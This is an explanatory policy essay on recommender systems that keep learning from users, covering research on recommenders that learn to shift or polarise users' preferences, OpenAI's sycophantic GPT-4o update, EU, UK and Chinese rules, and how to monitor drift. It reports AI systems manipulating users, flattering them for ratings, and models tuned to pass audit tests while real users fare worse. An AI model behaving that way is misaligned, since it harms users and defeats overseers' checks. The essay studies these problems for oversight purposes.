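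Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts correlated at −0.15 with people's own. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study, the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

People's likes and reposts also matched their values. Their replies were almost uncorrelated with their values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), presumably because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

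Suppose engineers have built a recommender that scores posts by the predicted chances of a like and a reply, with a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies. If a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's post and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it, the post scores 0.20 + 0.027 = 0.227. A post that infuriates her has a 1 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28 and ranks higher. If she and people like her keep replying to such posts, training might raise the predicted chance of a reply to 2 percent. Their replies would then have raised the score to 0.55 without engineers changing the weights.

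Epstein and colleagues say their results are consistent with such a loop, but they didn't test whether replies cause the mismatch. Their evidence on replies is also limited, because only about 65 (6.8 percent) of the 961 likes, reposts and replies they analysed were replies. The weight of 27 dates from the year before the study, and X may have changed it since.

### When changing the user pays

A recommender's engagement figures can also rise because its users' preferences changed. The worry that training might bring this about deliberately, in the sense of searching for ways to do it, rests on four premises:

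1. The operator trains the recommender to maximise engagement over a long period, and not only the next click.
2. Recommendations affect what people later want, or whether they keep using the service.
3. Some preferences lead to more engagement than others, for example because they make people's choices easier to predict.
4. Training can pick up the connection between certain recommendations now and more engagement later.

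If all of these are true, training will favour recommendations that move people towards the preferences that earn the most, even if nobody at the company intended it. This can happen without the recommender having any concept of persuasion, because training keeps whatever pattern of recommendations earns the most.

Companies train recommender systems for long-term engagement using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to increase its total reward over many steps. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a growing trend and cites work by YouTube and Meta. Some preferences very likely lead to more engagement than others, since any catalogue has more material for some tastes than for others.

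It is harder to show that recommendations change what people want. In the 2020 election experiments by Guess and colleagues, changing people's feeds for up to three months had no significant effect on their hostility towards the other party. Tastes in music or video may be easier to change than party loyalty, and three months may be too short to see an effect. Models of preference amplification, in which people's preferences drift towards the items they like in their feeds, are built on the assumption that recommendations change preferences, so they don't test it.

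A large platform has enough data to detect effects that no user would notice. Suppose that a pattern of recommendations raises people's click rate a month later from 10 to 10.1 percent. Reliably telling these rates apart takes about 1.4 million showings at each rate, a tiny share of what Kuaishou's OneRec processes in a day. Training might still miss such a weak influence, because it is harder to connect this month's click with last month's recommendation when the user has seen so much else in between.

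Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw the argument as a causal diagram. On the path that designers intend, a recommendation affects the user's recorded reactions, which determine the reward. On the other path, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which the system never observes directly, and these affect her later clicks and so the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call gaining reward along this path "user tampering". The engineers' reward formula stays the same, unlike at YouTube, where agents have edited the reward, so protecting the formula wouldn't prevent user tampering.

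They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes a different recommendation in some situation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This definition also covers helpful influence, such as spacing out cooking videos so that a user doesn't get tired of them. Finding user tampering therefore doesn't by itself show harm.

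### Simulated recommenders that changed their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to see whether training would produce such a strategy. Each simulated user received 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing a post from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a maximum probability of 75 percent. The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. It trained on five types of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing.

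The trained recommender spent most of the first quarter testing left-wing users' reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mainly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on types of partisan user that were absent from training. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, posts that matched their existing preferences.

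A rough calculation shows how a recommender can get more clicks by first showing a user posts she is unlikely to click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking a right-wing one, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts raised her chance of clicking left-wing posts to the maximum of 75 percent, those eight would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 posts, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A recommender that chose each post only to maximize the chance of the next click would never show her the right-wing posts, because she is always more likely to click a left-wing one.

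The researchers wrote the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan. The simulation therefore shows that training can find such an effect if it exists. A simple policy performed about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the posts, then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because training repeatedly produced a policy that polarised users, even though a milder one would have done nearly as well. The result could also reassure an operator, who might be able to stop polarising users with little loss in performance.

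Carroll and colleagues used a different simulation to measure how far a recommender shifts people's preferences and what is lost by preventing this. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Some preferences make users' choices less random, so a recommender gets more engagement from people who hold them. The researchers trained some recommenders to maximise engagement with the next choice only and others to maximise long-term engagement.

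Researchers scored the items that users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if their recommendations had been random. Training used all three scores, rather than only the first, for the versions of the recommender with a penalty.

| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
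|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but judged by users' initial preferences, the items they chose had slightly negative value. Adding the penalty fixed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Companies launch changes for gains of a fraction of a percent, so a loss of that size is a lot to ask of them.

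Nobody can observe preferences directly on a real platform, so Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on past logs to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. In the simulation, this model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's scores. When a long-term recommender was trained without a penalty on users simulated by this model, the estimated total of its three scores was 7.17, while the actual total was 3.36. The estimate was close for the version with the penalty. A company that used the model to screen recommenders would have rejected the harmful one but underestimated how bad it was.

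The choice of comparison is also debatable. If a user discovers jazz through her recommendations and comes to love it, both comparisons count against the recommender, because she didn't like jazz at the start and random recommendations would rarely have included it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will block some harmless changes. They also chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would gain by changing its users, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ.

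### Training for the next click only

An operator could try to remove the incentive by training the system only for the next click, so that it gets no reward for giving up clicks now to gain more later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that this usually works but can fail in ways engineers might not expect.

One test is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But if training counts only the current round, the program should learn to defect. In a recommender, cooperating would correspond to showing people something unpopular today because it will make them click more tomorrow.

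Ordinary short-horizon training almost always passed the test, but adding population-based training often made it fail. Population-based training runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had cooperated in one round scored better in the next, so the method was more likely to keep and duplicate them.

Q-learning sometimes failed even without population-based training. The researchers set it to ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs it still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it was often also receiving the point for cooperating in the previous round. Training credited that point to the current move.

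Testing several versions of a recommender and keeping the one with the best long-term figures is loosely similar to population-based training. Even if each version learns only from the next click, the company will tend to keep versions that happen to make people more engaged later. This selection pressure is probably weak with a handful of versions, but it would be stronger if agents ran hundreds of tests, as they can at YouTube.

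Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and they came back less often if the top article didn't interest them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent, so a recommender may need to be fairly good before this becomes a problem.

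The researchers tried to prevent these effects by rotating the copies among separate environments. A copy that gave something up to improve its environment would then leave the benefit to the next copy. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

Even if short-horizon training removes the incentive to shift people's preferences, those preferences can still shift. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-horizon (next-choice) recommender without a penalty scored 5.71 by users' preferences at the time and 1.99 by their starting preferences, a gap of 3.72. The gap for the long-term recommender was 7.57. By this measure, the short-horizon recommender shifted preferences about half as much as the long-term one, although nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so.

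The incentive still matters, because a recommender that is rewarded for changing people will keep finding new ways to do it, while a change that is only a side effect may be weaker or have no consistent direction. But someone whose interests have narrowed is just as badly off if it happened by accident. Short-horizon training also harms users. A misleading headline gets a click today and may drive the reader away next month, and a recommender can learn to avoid such headlines only if its training accounts for what happens after the first click.

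None of these papers shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change its users to increase later engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice had "yet to be measured". The 2025 and 2026 studies of X didn't measure it either. The Twitter audit, which Carroll and Dragan also worked on, recorded how people felt just after reading a tweet, and Epstein and colleagues compared people's values with their feeds. Neither tracked whether the ranking changed what people wanted, or whether the recommender had learned to cause such changes because they increased engagement.

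### When a few people's choices affect many

Some people's choices influence a recommender more than others'. In the 24 hours after Epstein and colleagues collected participants' feeds, their browser extension recorded 1,023 people viewing posts 31,536 times. The engagement data they analysed contained only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. A recommender that learned only from these reactions would infer everyone's preferences from about 15 percent of the users.

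This does harm mainly when the people who react have different tastes from those who don't. On X, the posts with the most engagement platform-wide matched participants' values less well than the posts participants had liked or reposted themselves. The high-engagement posts also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. This suggests that platform-wide engagement represents some users better than others, though it doesn't show that a small group produced that engagement.

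A few choices affect a recommender's estimates most when there is little other data. Suppose a new video has been shown 20 times and clicked once, so its estimated click rate is 5 percent. If five enthusiasts then see it and all click, the estimate rises to 6 in 25, or 24 percent. If the video had already been shown 10,000 times and clicked 500 times, the same five clicks would have left the estimate at about 5 percent. A change in the estimate can also alter the recommendations of people who have never reacted to the video.

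The error tends to correct itself. If the recommender shows the new video to another 1,000 people and 5 percent of them click, the estimate falls back to about 5.5 percent. That correction is enough if the video is merely dull, but if it spreads a dangerous rumour, another 1,000 people have already seen it. Learning from a few people is also how a recommender finds good material that nobody has heard of.

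Signals such as viewing time reduce the influence of the most active users, because everyone who watches produces them. The operator still decides whose behaviour counts. Kuaishou, for example, leaves the shortest viewing sessions out of part of OneRec's training.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

The best-documented parallel in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

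OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving memory and more recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Since OpenAI released the changes together, its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

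Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have 0.4 times the weight of the main reward, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.00 to 0.96. If they have 0.6 times the weight, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.14 to 1.10. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer training encourages, even if the scores stay the same.

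OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but had no launch test for sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a weak check partly because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get good ratings.

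A recommender company that trains on clicks and then judges the result by clicks can miss problems in the same way. If the ratings contributed, as OpenAI believes, the GPT-4o case also meets the first section's test for learning. If the raters had preferred blunt answers, someone else who typed the same question might have got a different reply.

The case supports the concern that quick approval differs from what people want on reflection. It doesn't show a system learning to change its users, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was rewarded for making people easier to please later. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people come to regret. But if preferences can shift, rewarding long-term satisfaction also rewards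 changing what satisfies people. A recommender company that replaced clicks with next month's survey scores would take the same risk.

Many recommenders would be harder to restore. OpenAI knew when it had released the update and could return to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours. A recommender that updates its parameters every minute has no such release date, and an older saved version would predict current choices less accurately.

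The problem would also be harder to notice in a feed. OpenAI concluded within two days of the release that something was wrong, and anyone can recognise a fawning answer by reading it. When a feed has shifted towards angry posts, each post may still look normal on its own, and each user sees only her own feed.

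## What oversight of a changing recommender requires

An auditor of a continuously trained recommender has no fixed version to examine. If a company copies new parameters to its serving machines every minute, as ByteDance does with Monolith's embeddings, it runs more than 500,000 versions of the model between annual audits. Auditors who test the model in March and publish in June describe a version that the company replaced about a minute after the test.

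The auditors' findings may still hold, since successive versions probably behave almost identically and the June model may give the same results on the test cases as the March model did. But the audit can't show whether it does, so someone has to keep measuring after the auditors leave and decide which results require action.

### Which changes need a review

Requiring a new safety review after every update would make updates too infrequent. If each review took three weeks, a company could retrain its recommender about 17 times a year, and the predictions would get worse between updates. Users could also be less safe, because the recommender couldn't learn from reports of a new scam until the next update.

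Counting changed parameters doesn't identify the important updates, since a model can change all its parameters and still produce the same recommendations. Counting changed recommendations isn't much better, because it doesn't measure harm. During a football World Cup, a video app might fill a third of everyone's feed with football without harming anyone. A shift that showed videos about self-starvation to one in every 500 teenagers could do serious harm but would hardly affect the total.

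A more practical rule is to review a change if it could overturn something the audit found. Suppose the auditors concluded that the recommender rarely shows extreme dieting videos to teenagers. A rise in those videos would call for a review, unlike a rise in football videos. For this to work, auditors have to replace vague conclusions such as "the company has adequate safeguards" with quantities that somebody can measure again for a named group of users, and state the level at which each conclusion no longer holds.

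The cause of a change matters mostly because it affects which remedy will work. If an engineer's edit caused the harm, the company can reverse the edit. If users' choices caused it, restoring last month's parameters may help only temporarily, because the model will train on the same kinds of choices again and the harm may return. The company would have to change what the model learns from, or add a filter that training can't undo.

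### What the EU's platform law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the EU's main law on large platforms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission is the main enforcer of those duties.

Article 34 requires these platforms to assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or serious harm to people's wellbeing, at least once a year and before they deploy a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A company knows when the second duty applies if it replaces its ranking model, but a model that changes gradually has no deployment date unless every parameter update counts as a new function. Under that reading, some platforms would have to assess risks every minute. Platforms will therefore probably not assess a gradual change until the next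 annual review.

Article 35 comes closer to covering gradual change. It requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and its examples include testing and adapting recommenders. This duty continues between assessments. If a company demotes dangerous videos and the model's learning cancels the demotion, as happened to the boost for new releases on YouTube Music, the measure is no longer effective, and the company is arguably in breach even though nobody there decided anything. But the company might not know, because the article doesn't specify how often to test.

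Article 37 adds an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. A learned change doesn't bring the next audit forward.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. These are criteria, such as which accounts a user follows, not the numbers inside the model. Platforms must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, which training can change. If a platform's terms describe followed accounts as the strongest influence, and the model comes to rely more on viewing time, the terms are out of date even though no engineer changed the system. A company can avoid this problem by describing its criteria so broadly that the description always fits.

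Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, according to a European Parliament summary. Users can then avoid recommendations tailored to their past behaviour, but the system may still change in response to people's choices. For example, a feed that shows everyone the day's most popular videos uses no personal profile but still depends on what other people chose.

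Article 40 of the DSA gives the Commission and national regulators access to the data they need to check compliance. They can also ask a company to explain how its recommender works and is tested. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. A delegated act, a more detailed law the Commission adopts under the DSA, has set out the procedure since October 2025. Its examples of data researchers may request include A/B test results and data used to personalise recommendations. Researchers could therefore ask for much of the data that outside audits lack.

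A right of access is useful only if the data still exist. Article 34 requires companies to keep the documents behind each risk assessment for three years, but these needn't include a working copy of the model. Article 72 partly fills this gap by letting the Commission order a company to give access to its algorithms and to retain documents, but the order has to come before the company overwrites what the Commission will later need.

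### Rules on high-risk AI, and on recommenders in Britain and China

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) deals with learning more directly, but Article 15(4) covers only systems that the act classes as high-risk and that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of what the act calls feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, recruiters using a job site might click mostly on the candidates at the top of a list. If the site trains on those clicks, an early bias towards men could reinforce itself.

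Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the act's requirements, must pass another after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. For example, the job site could specify at the outset that it retrains every week and that the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women will stay within three percentage points of each other. Weekly updates within that range would need no new assessment. If the gap grew to eight points, the provider could no longer claim that it had planned for the change.

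This is close to the rule suggested above, because the provider has to describe acceptable drift in advance. But it does not apply to most recommenders, because the act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education and access to credit but not ranking videos, posts or products. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final law omitted them. A system that targets job advertisements or ranks applicants can still qualify as high-risk.

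An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties even for the systems they cover. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the UK, the *Online Safety Act* (2023) requires a platform to carry out a further risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its design or operation. Like the DSA's wording, this fits changes a company decides to make better than it fits gradual drift in a system's behaviour. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. One measure in its code on illegal content applies to platforms that test recommender changes on real users and have a medium or high risk of at least two listed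 kinds of illegal content. During each test, these platforms should collect safety metrics that show whether the change would expose people to more illegal content.

Ofcom's measure would help to catch a dangerous redesign before launch. It doesn't apply when a model retrains, because the company isn't testing a variant. Like any A/B test, it would also miss a drift common to both versions. In its code for protecting children, Ofcom also asks platforms to keep certain kinds of content, including material that promotes suicide or eating disorders, out of children's recommendations. This measure applies however the content came to be recommended.

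China's *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendations*, in force since March 2022, require services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the regulator within ten working days of launch, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. If the filed information changes, the company has ten working days to update it. Most of this information would stay the same when a recommender changes by learning from user choices.

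A more relevant article of the provisions requires companies to review their algorithms' models, data and results regularly, and forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The reviews should cover gradual changes that happen without anyone editing the system, although the provisions don't define "regularly". The provisions also tell companies to promote "mainstream values", so reviewers may check whether a feed suits the government as well as whether it is safe.

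### The Commission's cases against X and TikTok

The Commission opened its inquiry into X in December 2023. In January 2025 it ordered X to preserve internal documents and information about future changes to the design and functioning of its recommender algorithms, from 17 January to 31 December 2025, according to Irish Legal News' *Elon Musk's X told to provide more information to EU investigation*. This order addresses changing recommenders more directly than most of the DSA does. The Commission also requested documents on recent changes and access to some of X's commercial data interfaces. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* that the Commission was examining the prominence of certain accounts, among other matters.

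The order's usefulness depends on what counts as information about a change. A memo about a new ranking formula clearly counts. But if X's parameters changed through training alone, there may be no memo, and only saved copies of the model would show what had changed. The order's published description doesn't mention such copies. The order also covers only future changes. Engagement with Elon Musk's posts jumped in July 2024, so if X had already overwritten its models from that month, an order in January couldn't recover them.

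In January 2026, during an outcry over sexualised images made with X's chatbot, Grok, the Commission extended the order to require X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *EU Commission Has Ordered X To Retain All Grok Documents* reported. On 26 January the Commission opened a new investigation into Grok and widened its existing one into X's recommender, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The widened investigation covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, as The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* reported.

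The DSA is best at handling changes like X's switch to a new kind of model, which X announced and could have assessed beforehand. Even so, a company may leave an obvious addition out of its assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If annual reports can omit a chatbot that millions of people use, they are unlikely to cover a slow change in a ranking model.

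In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA for other failings, which concerned its blue checkmarks, advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission doesn't publish the records behind its investigations and generally presumes that its evidence should stay confidential. The public may therefore never learn what X preserved under the 2025 order, or whether it was enough to reconstruct any past version of the feed.

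The fine may indirectly help outside audits. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access to public data and will no longer prohibit them in its terms from scraping the site, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X has six months to carry out the plan before an external audit. The EU's Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, judged the plan insufficient. Public posts also won't show what X recommended to whom.

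The case against TikTok has gone further on the recommender. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, which includes infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender, breaks the DSA (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission believes TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It wants TikTok to change the service's basic design, including the recommender.

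On 6 November, the European Commission made a second preliminary finding, about "rabbit holes" in TikTok's "For You" feed. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. This can do harm when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission believes that TikTok neither assessed the risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it.

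According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their explicit requests to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may do little. The Commission's suggested remedies include relying more on explicit preferences, disabling viewing time as a signal and regularly testing the algorithm. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can now reply, and if the Commission confirms its view, the fine could reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

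A change in the user state alone could produce a rabbit hole, so the finding doesn't depend on TikTok's model having learned anything from other users. Such learning could still make the effect stronger or weaker from month to month.

The distinction between the user state and the model's parameters matters for the proposal to disable viewing time. TikTok could stop feeding viewing times into the user state, so that lingering on a video no longer directly affected a person's own feed. The parameters would still reflect what the model had learned from earlier viewing times, and they would keep changing in response to new ones if viewing time remained a training target. A regulator would therefore have to specify both uses. Removing viewing time from training would also give the most active users more influence. Regular testing is the remedy most relevant to a model that keeps changing, and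 it could show whether any of the other remedies had worked.

Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. At the start of December 2026, however, the Commission had not made a final decision on either company's recommender.

### Ways to monitor a model that keeps learning

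Regular testing could mean many things. The measures in this table answer different questions, and most of them work better together.

| Measure | What it detects | Who needs access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model versions | Differences in behaviour between past dates, even if nobody was looking at the time | The company, which can run tests for a regulator | Storage, and keeping old code in working order |
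| Frozen copy beside the live model | How far real users' lists have moved, given the same user state and catalogue | The company | A second model in memory, and extra computing |
| Fixed test histories | Changes for the kinds of user that testers thought of | The company, or a regulator that can query the model | Writing histories and labelling items |
| Reserved random traffic | Changes in people's reactions, as distinct from changes in the model | The company, and researchers if it releases the data | Some less relevant recommendations |
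| Change log | Nothing by itself, but it can link a change to an edit | Regulators, and later researchers | Staff time |
| Review limits | Drift beyond an agreed level | The company, with a regulator checking | False alarms and delayed updates |

To reproduce a list of recommendations from March, the company needs March's parameters, code, catalogue and inputs, such as each video's number of likes. It should save the copy of the recommender that served users as well as the training copy. Saving everything once a week would probably be more useful than saving only the parameters every day, because nobody can run the parameters alone.

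A frozen copy avoids some of this work. The company keeps January's model running, sends it a sample of live requests and compares its lists, which users never see, with the ones users get. Because both models receive the same user state and candidates, the comparison measures how the model's behaviour has changed. Sampling one request in a thousand adds about a thousandth to the ranking work, although the company still has to hold the whole second model in memory.

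The frozen copy gets less useful with age. A copy frozen in January has no data on a video posted in April, so by summer the comparison may cover only a small part of what people watch. The company could freeze a new copy every three months, but then a slow drift might stay within the limit each quarter and still add up to a large change over two years.

Comparing a recommender with a stored or frozen model doesn't show whether its recommendations changed because of new data or because of engineers' edits. To test this, the company can train the old design on the new logs. If the old design's recommendations change in the same way, the edits weren't necessary for the change, and the new data probably caused it. This test requires a full training run, so it makes sense only after another measure has detected a possible problem.

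Fixed test histories don't age in the same way, provided that the items are fixed too. A company can give each history straight to the model, without automated accounts, and have it rank a set of labelled videos. With 2,000 histories and 20,000 videos, each run needs 40 million scores, which is little computation for a large platform. Labelling takes longer, about 670 hours in total if two people each spend a minute on every video. The test doesn't cover new slang, new trends or kinds of user that nobody thought to include, so testers would have to add histories and videos over time while keeping the old ones for comparison.

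The platform should apply its usual safety filters before showing people randomly chosen videos, and it has good reason to leave children out. The results then cover only adults' reactions to filtered videos, which is a limitation if the concern is about children.

A change log would have helped in several of the dated cases. It would record what engineers changed, when, and for what share of users, along with the dates of the training data and any edits made by software agents. With such a log, outsiders could have matched Meta's 63 emergency measures to changes in the news people saw. Regulators could see the log immediately, and researchers could see it after a few months, when it would be less valuable to competitors.

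### An illustrative drift threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. In January, auditors write 2,000 test histories that resemble those of teenagers who have watched a few dieting videos. The model ranks a fixed set of labelled videos for each history, and the auditors examine the top 25. Of these 50,000 recommendations, 2,000 (4 percent) promote extreme dieting.

To measure how much the figure varies by chance, the company then trains the model several times on identical logs and runs the test on each copy. The results have a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The company agrees with the regulator to run the test daily and start a review if the share reaches 4.5 percent.

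That limit is 3.3 standard deviations above the January figure. If chance variation follows a bell curve and is independent from day to day, a model that hasn't drifted will exceed it on about one day in 2,300, or roughly once every six years. A limit of 4.3 percent would detect drift sooner but cause about eight false alarms a year, and engineers may then stop taking alarms seriously.

Suppose users' choices now push the share up by 0.01 percentage points a day. Comparing each day with January would reveal the rise, but comparing each day with the day before wouldn't, because the typical chance difference between two days is about 20 times as large. The underlying share reaches the 4.5 percent limit after 50 days, but random variation will usually push a single day's result over the limit earlier, with an even chance of an alarm within 30 days. If nobody intervened, the share would rise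 to about 7.7 percent after a year.

Statistics determine how often the alarm is false, but people have to decide how much exposure is too much. If the live feed matches the test, a teenager who watches 200 videos a day sees eight of these videos at 4 percent and nine at 4.5 percent, which adds up to a million extra showings a day across a million such teenagers. A regulator might reasonably want a lower limit, or might object that 4 percent was already too high. A drift limit does not address the second objection, because it only restricts how far the recommender can move from the level the auditors approved.

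The average can also hide a large change for a few people. If the share rises from 10 to 30 percent for 20 of the 2,000 histories, the overall figure rises by only 0.2 points, too little to trigger an alarm. The company would need separate limits for groups chosen in advance, such as users recovering from an eating disorder, with enough histories in each group to give a steady result.

When an alarm goes off, the company should first run January's model on the same test. If that model no longer scores 4 percent, something is wrong with the test. Otherwise, engineers can check the change log for edits and, if they find none that could have caused the alarm, retrain the old design on the new logs. They can filter the videos in the meantime.

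If the review concludes that 4.5 percent is acceptable, the company could be tempted to make that the new starting point, with a new limit of 5 percent. After four such resets the starting point would be 6 percent, one and a half times the January figure, although nobody had approved an increase that large. Including the January figure in every report would show the total increase.

### What companies may object to

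Storing old models raises a privacy problem. An archived model may include an embedding for each user, and under the GDPR people can ask a company to erase their data. Someone who deletes her account in May could remain in the copy from March. The company can remove most of this information by deleting real users' embeddings before it archives the model, then creating artificial users for the test histories. Item embeddings would still contain a little information about the people who clicked, and with enough effort an attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model, which is a reason to restrict access and delete archives after a fixed period. The GDPR makes an exception to the right of erasure for data that another law requires a company to keep, but that law would have to state the requirement clearly.

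Companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. Their engineers publish a good deal about how their recommenders work, but the parameters reflect years of data that a competitor can't easily get. Under the DSA, a platform can ask to amend a researcher's request if granting it would expose trade secrets. A regulator usually doesn't need a copy of the parameters, because it can submit test histories and receive ranked lists while the model stays on the company's machines. The regulator then has to trust that the company ran the right model. Independent auditors could check this by comparing some of the lists with those that live users with similar histories received.

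Whether storing past versions of a recommender is too expensive depends on the size of the model. At an assumed price of $10 per terabyte per month, keeping a year of weekly copies would cost about $2,600 a month for a 5-terabyte model and $104,000 a month for a 200-terabyte model. The larger amount is small for a company the size of ByteDance but could be too much for a smaller one, which is an argument for requiring only the largest platforms to keep copies. Saving a copy every minute would cost about 10,000 times as much as saving one a week, and a regulator would have no use for most of the copies.

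The most difficult objection is manipulation. If a platform publishes its tests and limits, spammers can learn which material escapes notice. The platform can also adjust its model until it does well on the 2,000 test histories without helping similar real users. This can happen unintentionally, because engineers who see the score every day will tend to keep whatever improves it.

Publishing the categories and the results, but not the histories, would solve most of the first problem. For the second, the regulator could hold back some histories and submit them at unannounced times. If the company's recommender scored 4 percent on the company's own histories and 7 percent on the regulator's, the company's figure would no longer be credible. The company would see the regulator's histories whenever it ran them, so the regulator would need to replace them from time to time. It would also need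 to run the old and new sets side by side to keep the results comparable. A company that lets agents redesign its recommender should also prevent them from reading the scores on these histories.
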